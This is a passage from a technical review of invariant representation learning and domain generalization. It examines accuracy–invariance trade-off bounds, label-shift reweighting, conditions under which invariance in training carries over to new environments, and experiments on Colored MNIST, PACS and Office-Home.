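Each step removes 0.1 bits of information about the label and lowers accuracy by five points. The first step removes 0.045 bits about the hospital, and the last removes only 0.010. At 0.8 bits about the label, the representation leaks 0.036 bits about the hospital, compared with 0.059 for a point on the straight line. Exact invariance may therefore not be worth the lost accuracy for anyone who can accept a small leak.

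Zhao and colleagues used the straight line as a test, since any representation that leaks more than the line allows could be improved. They applied it to the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year and gender stands in for the environment. A representation with no information about gender could keep up to 0.63 bits about income, and a perfect predictor would have to leak 0.04 bits about gender. An ordinary neural network kept 0.22 bits about income and leaked 0.09 about gender, while an adversarially trained one kept 0.20 and leaked 0.07.

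The paper concludes that all four tested methods are strictly suboptimal. This follows only if the recorded attributes determine income, but people with the same age, education and occupation can earn different amounts. Some of the gap may therefore be noise that no method could remove.

### The cost in regression

For numerical labels, Zhao and colleagues replace information with explained variance. Let the environment also be a number A, such as the age of a hospital's scanner, and let ρ be its correlation with the label. If Z explains none of the variance of A, then

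Var(E[Y | Z]) ≤ (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y),

so the cost is at least the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on A would explain. In the other direction, if Z explains all the variance of the label, it must explain at least a share ρ² of the variance of A.

They also derive the whole curve between these two limits. If Z explains a share α of the variance of A, where α is at most ρ², then the share of the label's variance that it explains is at most

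(|ρ|√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))².

With a correlation of 0.6, the curve is very steep near exact invariance.

| Share of the variance of A that Z explains | Highest share of the label's variance that Z can explain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% |

Letting through 1% of the variance of A recovers a quarter of the loss. The recovery is steep at first because it depends on the square root of α, whose slope is infinite at zero, so the same happens for every correlation other than 0, 1 and −1.

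The bounds assume that Y and A are linear functions of some set of features of the input, possibly an infinite one. If those features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bounds are exact. The best invariant representation is then what remains of the label after a regression on A:

Z = Y − (Cov(Y, A) / Var(A)) · A.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the true limit may be lower than the formula suggests.

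### A bound on source and target error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a lower bound on the sum of the source and target error rates. The bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two equally large environments, the divergence between their label distributions equals I(E; Y).

The proof compares four distributions of labels: the true labels in the source, the predictions in the source, the predictions in the target, and the true labels in the target. The distance from the first to the last is at most the sum of the three steps between them. In each domain, the distance between the true labels and the predictions is at most the square root of the error rate. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the distance between the feature distributions, because a predictor cannot add differences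 that the features lack. Hence

d(labels) ≤ d(features) + √(source error) + √(target error).

When the labels are at least as far apart as the features, this gives

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(features))².

For North and South, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.119 and the distance is 0.345. With exactly invariant features, the errors therefore add up to at least 0.059. These figures use base-2 logarithms, as the paper does, so the divergence lies between 0 and 1. Natural logarithms would give a weaker bound of 0.041.

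The simple count of errors gave 0.4 for the same hospitals, almost seven times as much. This count also extends to features that are only approximately invariant. If the share of positive predictions differs by at most δ between the domains, the errors add up to at least Δ − δ. The paper notes that its bound is not the tightest. In its example where alignment swaps the classes, the errors add up to 1 but the bound is 0.

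Neither limit depends on how a method achieves invariance. The paper shows, for instance, that using separate representations for the source and the target does not avoid the bound. Reducing the source error does not avoid it either, because the target error then has to make up more of the total.

The paper also reports experiments with domain-adversarial networks trained on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, though the experiments did not isolate class proportions as the cause.

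### Matching within classes instead

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* responds to the bound by changing the kind of invariance. Under ordinary label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Raw images rarely meet this condition, because a handwritten 3 can look different in another collection. Generalized label shift requires only that some representation of the inputs meet the condition, which is class-conditional invariance between source and target. A constant representation satisfies this requirement, but so does the correct label, whatever the class proportions are, so exact invariance no longer rules out perfect prediction.

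Without target labels, we cannot match features within classes directly. The paper therefore gives each source example a weight, the ratio of its class's share in the target to its share in the source:

w_y = P_T(Y = y) / P_S(Y = y),

where T is the target and S the source. If generalized label shift holds, the weighted source features have the same distribution as the target features. The method trains the representation to make these two distributions match.

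We can estimate the weights from a classifier's predictions. Suppose half the source patients are sick and the classifier is right 90% of the time in each class. If it calls 82% of the target patients sick, the weights for sick and healthy patients satisfy

0.45 · w₁ + 0.05 · w₀ = 0.82 and 0.05 · w₁ + 0.45 · w₀ = 0.18.

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, so 90% of the target patients are sick. A constant classifier would give only one useful equation, 0.5 · w₁ + 0.5 · w₀ = 1, which many pairs of weights satisfy. With finite samples, solving the equations exactly can be unstable, so the method uses the non-negative weights that fit them best.

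Under generalized label shift, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate within any source class. For this classifier that limit is 0.2, whereas matching the unweighted features would make the errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a 100% error rate on one class, so its limit is 2, which two error rates can never exceed anyway.

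However, matching the weighted features does not guarantee that they match within each class. In the example with swapped classes, both classes are equally common in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the features match perfectly despite the swap. The paper proves that matching is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, the same one in both domains, but checking this condition requires target labels. Wrong weights can also persist, because once the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those weights.

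The method still worked well in the paper's 2020 experiments. On 100 tasks built from two digit collections with different subsets of classes, the weighted version of domain-adversarial training always beat the unweighted one, by 6.55 points on average. In another test, the source contained only 30% of the examples from half of its classes. Plain domain-adversarial training reached 83.2% accuracy. Giving the classification loss the correct weights raised this to 84.5%, while weighting the adversarial loss raised it to 94.4%. This suggests the unweighted alignment caused most of the lost accuracy. All these figures are based on the best target accuracy reached during training, which a practitioner could not identify without target labels.

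Later work has extended the idea to numerical labels. *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) predicts where a person is looking. It fits a truncated Gaussian to the model's predictions on the target and uses this distribution to weight the source examples. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) keeps the stricter assumption of ordinary label shift but allows a fraction of the sources to be arbitrarily corrupt.

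### The cost that remains

Class-conditional invariance can still reduce accuracy when the input does not determine the label. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies this for fairness, where a sensitive attribute replaces the environment. The vertical coordinate of the plane becomes I(Z; E | Y), the information Z carries about E once we know the label.

One theorem covers inputs that consist of the environment E and other features X, where X is independent of E given the label and every combination of label and environment can occur. Under these assumptions, exact class-conditional invariance limits a model to what it could predict from X alone.

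In the earlier example of two equally large hospitals, 50% of patients are sick in one and 90% in the other, and the medical reading is right 90% of the time. The reading alone contains 0.456 bits about the diagnosis. The reading and the hospital together contain 0.518 bits, because a negative reading is less reassuring where most patients are sick. Exact invariance therefore loses 0.062 bits. The best yes-or-no answers are right 90% of the time either way, so the loss affects only how well the model's probabilities reflect the risk.

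Xu also proves that if we can choose between predictors at random and reveal which one was chosen, the best attainable trade-off curve is concave, and mixing two predictors can get arbitrarily close to any point on it. Each further equal reduction in environment information therefore loses at least as much information about the label as the one before. On a dataset of bank customers, the predictions lost little label information until the invariance violation was nearly zero, and then the loss rose sharply.

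Predictive invariance raises a different problem when the environment affects the label directly. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria. The same X-ray can then lead to different diagnoses, and in general no representation of the X-ray can make the hospital irrelevant to predicting the diagnosis.

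They split the label information that a representation loses into three terms:

I(Y; X | Z) = I(Y; E | Z) + I(Y; X | E, Z) − I(Y; E | X).

The first term on the right measures the violation of predictive invariance. The second measures what the input could still add if we knew both the representation and the environment. The third does not depend on the representation. Reducing the first term therefore helps only if the second grows by less.

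A version of their simulation makes this concrete. Each environment has its own effect e, and the model observes two features, c and s, each equal to e plus independent noise. The label is

Y = c + e + noise,

and e and all the noise terms have variance 1. The feature s has no effect on the label, so a method that seeks causes would discard it. But s helps to estimate e, which does affect the label. Using both features gives an expected squared error of 1.33 in a new environment, compared with 1.5 for c alone. No linear combination of c and s satisfies predictive invariance here. Even a constant fails, because the average label in an environment is 2e.

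Their alternative gives each training environment its own offset, estimates how much these offsets vary, and averages over that variation when predicting in a new environment. In the simulation, it came close to the lowest possible risk when the environments differed by an offset, and it beat ERM, IRM and V-REx even when the environments did not differ in this way.

Their results on real molecules are harder to interpret. In one test, the method was 82.8% accurate, compared with 79.0% for ERM and 72.1% for IRM, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.05 points between runs. We would expect such stability if the method predicted the more common class for almost every molecule. If 82.8% of the molecules belonged to one class, always predicting that class with a probability of 82.8% would give a mean squared error of 0.142, slightly lower than the method's 0.149. The result may therefore show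 only that the other methods did worse than a constant prediction.

### Finite data and new environments

All these limits describe the best possible model for a known distribution. Slavutsky and Blei divide the risk of a model trained on finite data into a part that no model could avoid without access to the environment, a part due to the limits of the chosen model family, and a part due to estimation from a sample. The loss in the corner results of the information plane belongs to the second part, because it comes from allowing only invariant representations. That loss doesn't include estimation error, so a network trained on too little data can be far from the frontier even if its objective is right.

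Finite samples also distort the invariance score. Xu gives a formula for the bias of the usual estimate of I(Z; E | Y), which replaces probabilities with observed frequencies. With two labels, two environments and a yes-or-no output, the bias is about 1/n nats for n examples. With 100 examples, an exactly invariant predictor would appear to leak about 0.01 nats on average. Removing the last traces of environment information reduces accuracy the most per nat, so a penalty on this estimate could sacrifice accuracy to remove an apparent leak that is only estimation bias.

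The other omission is any environment absent from training. Zhao and colleagues apply their first limit to domain generalization, but it bounds only the average error over the training environments. It shows how much invariance reduces accuracy there, but not whether the model gains accuracy elsewhere. The three-valued representation for North and South is undefined for a third hospital, because its rule for marking patients undecided depends on which of the two hospitals they come from.

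*On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues) extends the joint-error bound to several training environments and an unseen target. Suppose the label proportions in the target differ greatly from those in training. If the target's features resemble the training features, a model with a low training loss must have a high target loss. If they look different, the lower bound is weaker, but a small training loss no longer guarantees a small target loss. Reweighting cannot resolve this in domain generalization, because the weights depend on the target's class proportions, which are unknown during training.

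## When invariance seen in training carries over to new environments

Training data alone cannot guarantee that invariance across the training environments will lead to good predictions in a new one. Such a guarantee would justify losing some accuracy in training. Each result that establishes one adds an assumption about the new environment, which researchers often cannot check without data from that environment.

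### Why no representation always beats a constant

The source's support is the set of inputs that can occur in the source. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) prove that for every target outside this support where a learned representation beats a constant one, there are many where the learned representation does worse.

The proof constructs the bad targets. Suppose 60% of the source patients are healthy, so the best constant prediction is "healthy". A model can beat this only by sometimes answering differently, so there must be some unfamiliar scan that it calls sick. At a new hospital, 90% of patients could have this scan and be healthy, while the other 10% resemble the source patients. The constant prediction would misdiagnose 4% of patients there, and the model would misdiagnose at least 90%. Nothing in the source data contradicts the new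 labels, because the scan never occurs there.

The general version allows for randomness in the representation. Let p be the probability that the model calls the scan sick, and δ the share of patients who resemble the source. The constant's error is at most δ and the model's is at least (1 − δ)p, so the model does worse whenever

δ < p / (1 + p).

Infinitely many values of δ satisfy this, and each gives a different bad target.

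However, the theorem shows only that these targets are possible, not that they are likely. For example, a model is very unlikely to be deployed in a hospital where nearly every patient has the same scan and the model misreads it. New scans usually resemble old ones, but the proof does not use this resemblance. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why domain-generalization methods had failed to beat ERM. But the result compares every representation, including one trained with ERM, with a constant representation, so it gives no reason to expect ERM and the other methods to perform equally well.

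They also measured how much it helps to include the target style when training a representation on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A representation trained on all four styles had an average log likelihood of −0.8 on the target style, where 0 is perfect. Leaving the target style out of the representation's training reduced this to −4.2. These are worst-case figures, because the final classifiers also trained on target images with deliberately wrong labels.

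### Matching supports instead of distributions

The same paper gives exact conditions for success under a form of covariate shift. The inputs may change between environments, but the best prediction for a given input must stay the same. If accuracy is the goal, only the most likely label has to stay the same, not its probability. Every environment must also contain inputs for each possible best prediction, for example some best predicted as "sick" and some as "healthy".

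The theorem considers a learner who knows the source distribution exactly and picks any predictor with the lowest source risk. Several predictors may tie for the lowest risk, so the representation's score is the target risk of the worst of them, averaged over pairs of source and target. Ruan and colleagues prove that a representation Z is optimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Z keeps all the label information needed for the best predictions in every environment.
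- Z has the same support in every environment.

The second condition matters because source data cannot determine the right prediction for a value of Z that occurs only in the target. When a value occurs in both, the first condition ensures that the best source prediction is also the best target prediction. A constant representation has the same support everywhere but loses the label information. A representation that combines the diagnosis with the scanner's logo keeps that information but takes different values in different hospitals.

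Matching supports is a much weaker requirement than matching distributions. In North 70% of patients are sick and in South 30% are, so any predictor that uses features with the same distribution in both has error rates that add up to at least 0.4. But if the representation is the correct diagnosis, its support is {sick, healthy} in both, and a predictor that uses it makes no errors. When the conditions hold, training on Z in one source is as good as training on the original inputs in the target.

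The theorem assumes unlimited source data. A value that one patient in a million produces belongs to the support, but a sample of a thousand patients will almost certainly miss it. The training objectives used in practice are also stricter than the theorem. One penalizes the information that Z contains about the environment, and this penalty reaches zero only when Z has the same distribution in every environment, not just the same support. With labelled data, Ruan and colleagues use the class-conditional version, which avoids the conflict that arises when class proportions differ between environments.

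### How captions can replace target labels

Checking whether a representation keeps all the label information in the target normally requires target labels. Ruan and colleagues show that a second description of each input, such as a caption for a picture, can replace them. Among the representations with the same support in every environment, they choose one with as much information as possible about the caption. This representation is optimal if pictures with the same distribution of captions have the same best label and each of these caption distributions occurs in every environment.

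Cropping or recolouring a picture usually preserves its label, but a cropped sketch is still a sketch, so these changes don't link it to a photograph of the same animal. A caption such as "a dog with a ball" could describe both. Captions meet the second condition only approximately, because some mention that the picture is a sketch.

An experiment on PACS tested this condition by varying how images were paired during training. Pairing images of the same class across styles worked well, while pairing them only within a style worked badly. Pairing across styles 10% of the time and within a style the rest of the time also worked very well, so the condition may not have to hold exactly.

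Ruan and colleagues use this theory to explain the robustness of CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. In their 2022 tests, a linear classifier on CLIP's features reached 93.7% accuracy on unseen PACS styles, compared with 87.2% for the best earlier method. Adding a small network trained with their invariance penalty raised this to 94.9%, although they used target accuracy to choose the network's settings. Most of the improvement came from CLIP itself, but the comparison does not show how much the captions contributed, because CLIP's training set was also far larger than those of the earlier methods.

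On camera-trap images of wild animals, CLIP with the additional network reached 40.6% accuracy, while ERM reached 53.0%. Ruan and colleagues attribute CLIP's lower accuracy to a lack of such images in its training data. When they also trained the additional network on labelled images from the target cameras, accuracy rose to 76.5%. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to depend on training on images like those in the target, so the negative result applies to CLIP too.

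### Variation and informativeness

Ye and colleagues replace exact conditions with degrees of invariance. Their framework assumes equally common classes and measures two properties of each feature φ. Variation is the largest difference between environments in the feature's distribution within a class:

V(φ) = max ρ(P₁(φ | y), P₂(φ | y)), over every label y and every pair of environments.

Informativeness measures how far apart the classes are. For each pair of labels, it takes the environment that separates them least, and then averages over the pairs:

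I(φ) = average over pairs y ≠ y′ of [min ρ(Pₑ(φ | y), Pₑ(φ | y′)) over environments e].

Here ρ is a distance between distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose a medical reading is right 90% of the time in one training hospital and 80% of the time in another, for both sick and healthy patients. Its variation is the difference between the two rates, 0.1. In the second hospital, 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones test positive, so its informativeness is the difference between those rates, 0.6. A constant and a coin toss both have zero variation and zero informativeness.

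An expansion function s limits how much variation can grow outside the training environments. It never decreases, is never smaller than its input, and approaches zero as its input does. A problem is learnable if there is an expansion function s and a threshold δ such that

V(φ) over all environments ≤ s(V(φ) over the training environments)

for every feature φ with an informativeness of at least δ in training. If the medical reading is right only half the time in some new hospital, its variation over all hospitals is 0.4, so s(0.1) must be at least 0.4. If all environments are identical, s(x) = x is enough.

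Some problems have no expansion function for any useful threshold. In the earlier example of two spurious features that cancel out, their sum has zero variation in training but reverses its relation to the label in a third environment. Because s(0) must be 0, no expansion function can allow for this change. Raising the threshold δ does not help, because the sum has an informativeness of 0.995 and the invariant feature has only 0.68, so any threshold that excludes the sum also excludes the invariant feature.

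Learnability is therefore an assumption about the unseen environments, and the training data cannot confirm it. The framework makes this assumption precise with an expansion function, which can be steeper or flatter depending on the problem.

### Why uninformative features do not count

The threshold δ excludes features that are stable in training only because nothing there activates them. For example, a detector for a watermark that appears in none of the training pictures always returns zero, so its variation in training is zero. If the watermark appears on half the pictures in a new environment, the detector's variation there is large. Without a threshold, this one detector would make the problem unlearnable, even though it does not help predict the label.

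However, the detector remains in the network even when the definition excludes it. Because the detector is always zero in training, the training loss does not determine the weight that the final predictor gives it. A nonzero weight could change predictions once watermarks appear. Ruan and colleagues rule out this kind of support mismatch.

Ye and colleagues looked for an expansion function in Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks with more than five algorithms and plotted about 2 million features, comparing each one's variation in the training environments with its variation across all environments. Some uninformative features varied very little in training but a lot in other environments, so they concluded that the problem was not learnable with an informativeness threshold of δ = 0. With δ at 0.15 or more, they could draw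 an expansion function above all the remaining features. Higher thresholds allowed flatter functions.

This is good evidence that informative features behaved better on this dataset. It is weaker evidence that an expansion function exists in general, because for any finite set of features with nonzero variation in training, some expansion function passes above all of them, if necessary by rising very steeply near zero. The useful finding is how steep the function had to be, which Ye and colleagues needed the unseen style to measure.

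### What the error bounds guarantee

The framework leads to bounds on the generalization gap, which is a model's worst loss over all environments minus its worst loss over the training environments. If the final predictor is linear, the gap is at most

constant × s(V),

where V is now the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features. The constant depends on the number of features and the largest possible loss. For a general final predictor, the bound becomes

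constant × s(V)^(α² / (α + d)²),

where d is the number of features and α describes how quickly their distributions tail off. If α equals d, the exponent is ¼, so reducing s(V) to 0.01 reduces this factor only to 0.32. If α is much smaller than d, the exponent is close to zero and reducing variation barely changes the bound. For Gaussian features, α can be much larger than d, and the bound is then almost proportional to s(V).

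Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that this dependence on s is sometimes unavoidable. For a broad class of expansion functions, they construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant times s(V), even for the classifier with the lowest training loss at that level of variation. For this result, they measure variation with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

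A constant prediction can be equally bad in every environment, so a small gap does not imply a small error. A useful guarantee therefore needs both low training loss and low variation, and Ye and colleagues use both in their rule for selecting models.

The upper bounds also require learnability at a threshold equal to the lowest informativeness of any weighted sum of the model's features, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the features are normally distributed with the same covariances in every class. If there are at least as many features as classes, some weighted sum has the same distribution in every class, so its informativeness is zero. The bounds then require learnability with δ = 0, the case that failed on Office-Home. Real features are not exactly normal, but a network with thousands of features and 65 classes probably has some weighted sum that carries very little information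 about the label.

### How many environments IRM needs

A theorem about IRM shows that, for linear data, invariance in training can carry over to new environments. It assumes that the label is a weighted sum of hidden invariant features, plus zero-mean noise independent of those features. The model observes d linear mixtures of the invariant features and spurious ones. The spurious features can be related to the noise in any way, but a linear map must be able to recover the invariant features from the inputs.

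A linear representation of rank r keeps r independent directions of the input. If the best predictor on this representation is the same in all training environments, it is the same in every possible environment, provided that r is above zero and there are more than

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments. With 10 inputs, this means 20 environments for a representation that keeps one direction, 14 for one that keeps two, and 8 for one that keeps five. With 100 inputs, a representation that keeps half the directions needs 53. Tests on PACS and Office-Home usually have three training environments.

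The environments must also be in what the theorem calls linear general position. If ε is the noise in the label, each environment e defines a vector for any direction x:

Eₑ[XXᵀ]x − Eₑ[Xε].

For every nonzero x, these vectors must span more than d − r dimensions. Environments must therefore differ in how the inputs vary together or in how the inputs relate to the noise. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as one environment. Almost any set of distinct environments satisfies the condition mathematically, but if two of them are nearly identical, a finite sample may not reveal the difference.

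Requiring r to be above zero excludes the representation that maps every input to zero. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so IRM can still succeed with fewer environments, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

### When an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk

A predictor can be invariant in every environment and still have a higher worst-case risk than some other predictor. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition that rules this out. Let h(X) be a feature with predictive invariance. Every possible environment must have a modified version, also a possible environment, in which the full input gives no more information about the label than h(X) does.

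One example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could recreate the wind and lighting in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a plain screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help identify it. If the possible environments include such studio versions, a predictor based on the animal's appearance has the lowest worst-case risk.

The modification leaves the relation between h(X) and the label unchanged, so the invariant predictor has the same risk in the original and modified environments. No other predictor can have lower risk in the modified environment, so every other predictor's worst-case risk is at least as high as the invariant predictor's. Koyama and Yamaguchi describe the condition as necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient.

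In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, whether invariance gives the lowest worst-case loss depends on the set of possible environments. The best predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. If the possible environments include one in which colour is wrong half the time, colour is useless there, so no predictor can have a worst-case loss below 0.375. But if colour is wrong between 10% and 30% of the time in every possible environment, a predictor that uses both bits can reduce the worst-case loss to 0.328, so requiring invariance would increase the worst-case loss.

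A set of environments can also be too large. If it includes photographs taken in complete darkness, the animal's appearance no longer has a stable relation to the label, because those photographs are all black. Koyama and Yamaguchi conclude that no reasonable solution exists in that case.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a result about IRM itself that doesn't require linear data. They divide the input into X₁ and X₂, fix the distribution of Y given X₁, and let everything else change arbitrarily. Any exact solution of IRM over continuous functions then minimizes the worst-case squared error under four conditions:

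- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, the last condition changes. At least two labels must be possible for every value of X₁.

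The third condition is easy to meet by making the representation large enough. The first is much harder, because it requires invariance to carry over from training to new environments. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that they have no sufficient conditions for this in their general setting, so their theorem assumes it, whereas the linear theorem gives conditions under which it holds. Their theorem also applies to exact solutions of IRM, which training with the IRMv1 penalty may not find.

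### When ordinary training is already invariant

If the best predictor from the full input is the same in every environment, pooling the data does no harm. Zheng and Teng (2026) prove a linear version of this for ERM in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*. If the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, and neither the environment nor other variables affect the linear relation between causes and label, least squares on the pooled data gives the invariant coefficients. The proof also assumes that the label noise is independent of all the inputs, so the inputs can't include effects of the label.

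The regression in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂ violates this requirement. If the noise in Y has variance σ_Y² and the noise in X₂ has variance σ₂², least squares gives X₂ a coefficient of

σ_Y² / (σ_Y² + σ₂²).

Zheng and Teng observe that this coefficient approaches zero as σ₂² grows, so ERM approaches the invariant predictor. They conclude that larger differences between training environments help ERM learn invariant predictions.

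The formula shows that ERM improves here because X₂ is a worse predictor on average, not because the environments differ. Suppose σ_Y² is 10 in two equally large environments. If σ₂² is 1 in one and 199 in the other, pooled least squares gives X₂ a coefficient of 10/110 ≈ 0.09. If σ₂² is 100 in both, the environments are identical and the coefficient is the same.

The paper's Colored MNIST experiment has the same ambiguity. With the usual training environments, where colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, ERM reached 28.3% accuracy in the test environment. Changing the 20% to 50% raised this to 49.5%. This made the environments differ more, but it also reduced colour's average reliability in training from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%. Either change could explain the improvement. Training on two environments with colour wrong 30% of the time in both would have distinguished these explanations.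 The paper's more general theorems do not resolve the ambiguity, because their proofs treat a lower bound on error as an upper bound.

Differences between environments help methods that look for invariance by revealing which features are unstable. In the same experiment, IRM's test accuracy rose from 15.2% to 57.4%.

### Adding environments and aligning them

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, derive a bound that gives invariance and diversity separate roles. They divide features into three groups. Invariant features have the same distribution in every source and target domain. Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in every source but a different one in some target. Variant features have different distributions across sources. For example, if every training picture was taken in daytime and the target includes night, brightness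 could be a spurious invariant feature.

In simplified form, their bound on the target risk is

source risk + variant-feature terms + spurious-invariant term + difference in labelling rules.

The variant-feature terms measure how much the variant features differ among the sources and how far the target falls outside the range expected from the sources. Aligning the sources can reduce both terms to zero, but it cannot reduce the spurious-invariant term, because the spurious invariant features already match across the sources. Adding night pictures to the training data can help by turning brightness into a variant feature, which alignment can then remove. But adding environments that differ only in features that already vary does not reduce the spurious-invariant term, and it may increase the differences among the sources.

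The paper's example of a spurious invariant feature does not fit the paper's definition of one. All the training pictures show black cats and white dogs, while the target has white cats and black dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both training and target, so colour has the same overall distribution. Because the definition does not use labels, colour would count as an invariant feature. The bound could account for the reversal only through the difference in labelling rules.

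The bound also assumes that the invariant features determine the label exactly, which rules out a constant representation as well as noisy labels. Its spurious-invariant term takes the maximum over all predictors the model could represent, so a trained model that ignores brightness gets the same value as one that relies on it. The bound explains why alignment and added diversity can complement each other, but it isn't useful for ranking trained models.

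Wang and colleagues created new environments with MixStyle, which works inside the network to mix the style statistics of images from different sources. They started with three sources and added one or three mixed environments.

| Dataset | Average target accuracy, 3 environments | 4 environments | 6 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG (four collections of digits) | 62.3% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
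| PACS | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

The improvement was large for digits and very small for Office-Home, even though both gained the same number of environments. This is consistent with the theory, in which new environments help only if they change the right features. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure which features changed, so the experiment does not establish why the improvements differed.

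Wang and colleagues also combined MixStyle with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between sources. For 7 of the 12 target environments, the combination clearly had a smaller gap between target and source error than either method alone. But an uninformative model can score well on this measure, because a higher source error also makes the gap smaller. For photographs in PACS, alignment increased both the gap and the training error. They suspect that it had removed information about the classes.

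## What happens to accuracy as the invariance penalty grows

In theory, an invariance penalty can either help or hurt a model in a new environment. Some experiments that vary the penalty's weight find both effects, with accuracy there rising at moderate weights and falling at large ones. The evidence for the fall is usually stronger.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known success of an invariance penalty is on Colored MNIST, and the way Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset explains much of that success. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured the digits based on the resulting labels. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape can.

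They trained small networks ten times with each method. The last two rows of the table are calculations, not measurements.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that predicted from colour alone would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. No classifier could do better than 85% on fresh examples from the training environments, so the ERM network, at 87.4%, must also have memorized some of its training examples. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training and 49.8 points higher in the test. It still did 6.1 points worse in the test than the network given no colour information, and its test accuracy varied more from run to run.

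These results compare no penalty with one way of applying a penalty, so they don't show how accuracy changes at intermediate or larger penalties. The dataset also suits the method unusually well, because shape is equally reliable in every environment, the classes are balanced, and the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test. Few collections of photographs have a feature as stable as shape is here.

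### A sweep of penalty weights on PACS

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a sweep of penalty weights from 0 to 10 on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which six small networks process features from a shared image encoder and a router sets how much each network contributes for a given picture. Within each class, the penalty compares an expert's features across training styles. It is strongest where the router gives that expert a large weight in both styles.

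The model trains on three styles, and the fourth is the target. The results for each penalty weight are the remaining discrepancy between training styles within a class, the target accuracy, and the accuracy of a probe. The probe is a separate classifier that predicts a picture's style from its features. Guessing among the three training styles would be right about a third of the time.

| Penalty weight | Discrepancy between styles | Probe accuracy | Target accuracy |
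|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Both invariance scores improve each time the penalty increases, but target accuracy does not. The smallest penalty halves the discrepancy and leaves target accuracy unchanged. Between weights of 0.001 and 1, the discrepancy falls by only a fifth, while the probe score falls by 17 points. The two scores therefore measure different things, and neither has a turning point at 0.01, where target accuracy is highest.

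At a weight of 10, all three measurements are close to what a constant representation would give. The discrepancy is almost zero, the probe is barely better than guessing, and target accuracy is near the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven classes. The penalty alone does not require this outcome, because a representation that gave each class its own point would also have no discrepancy within classes and could classify every picture correctly. The sweep does not report accuracy on the training styles, so it does not show whether the model stopped distinguishing the classes everywhere or only in the target.

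The peak at 0.01 is much less certain than the collapse at 10, because accuracy rises only 2.4 points above its value at a weight of 0 before falling 73 points below it. All the target accuracies correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 409: 365 at weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.1, 375 at 0.01, 344 at 1 and 66 at 10. Since 409 is about a fifth of the 2,048 paintings in PACS, the target was probably a held-out fifth of them. If so, the improvement at the peak amounts to ten pictures. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, although using the same pictures at every weight makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

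Other tests in the paper give better evidence that a moderate penalty can help. Averaged over all four choices of target style, the full method reached 90.9% accuracy, and removing the invariance penalty reduced this to 86.9%. But the benefit depends on the rest of the method. A mixture of experts with no penalty or extra terms reached 89.1%, and adding the penalty without the two terms that control the router gave 89.0%. Penalizing differences between all pairs of styles equally, for every class and expert, reduced accuracy to 87.1%.

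Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalizing a random selection of pairs, which gave 87.0%. Their diagnostics show that this selection was almost identical to penalizing everything, with an overlap of 95%, so the test provides little evidence about random selection or about whether the router's choice of pairs matters.

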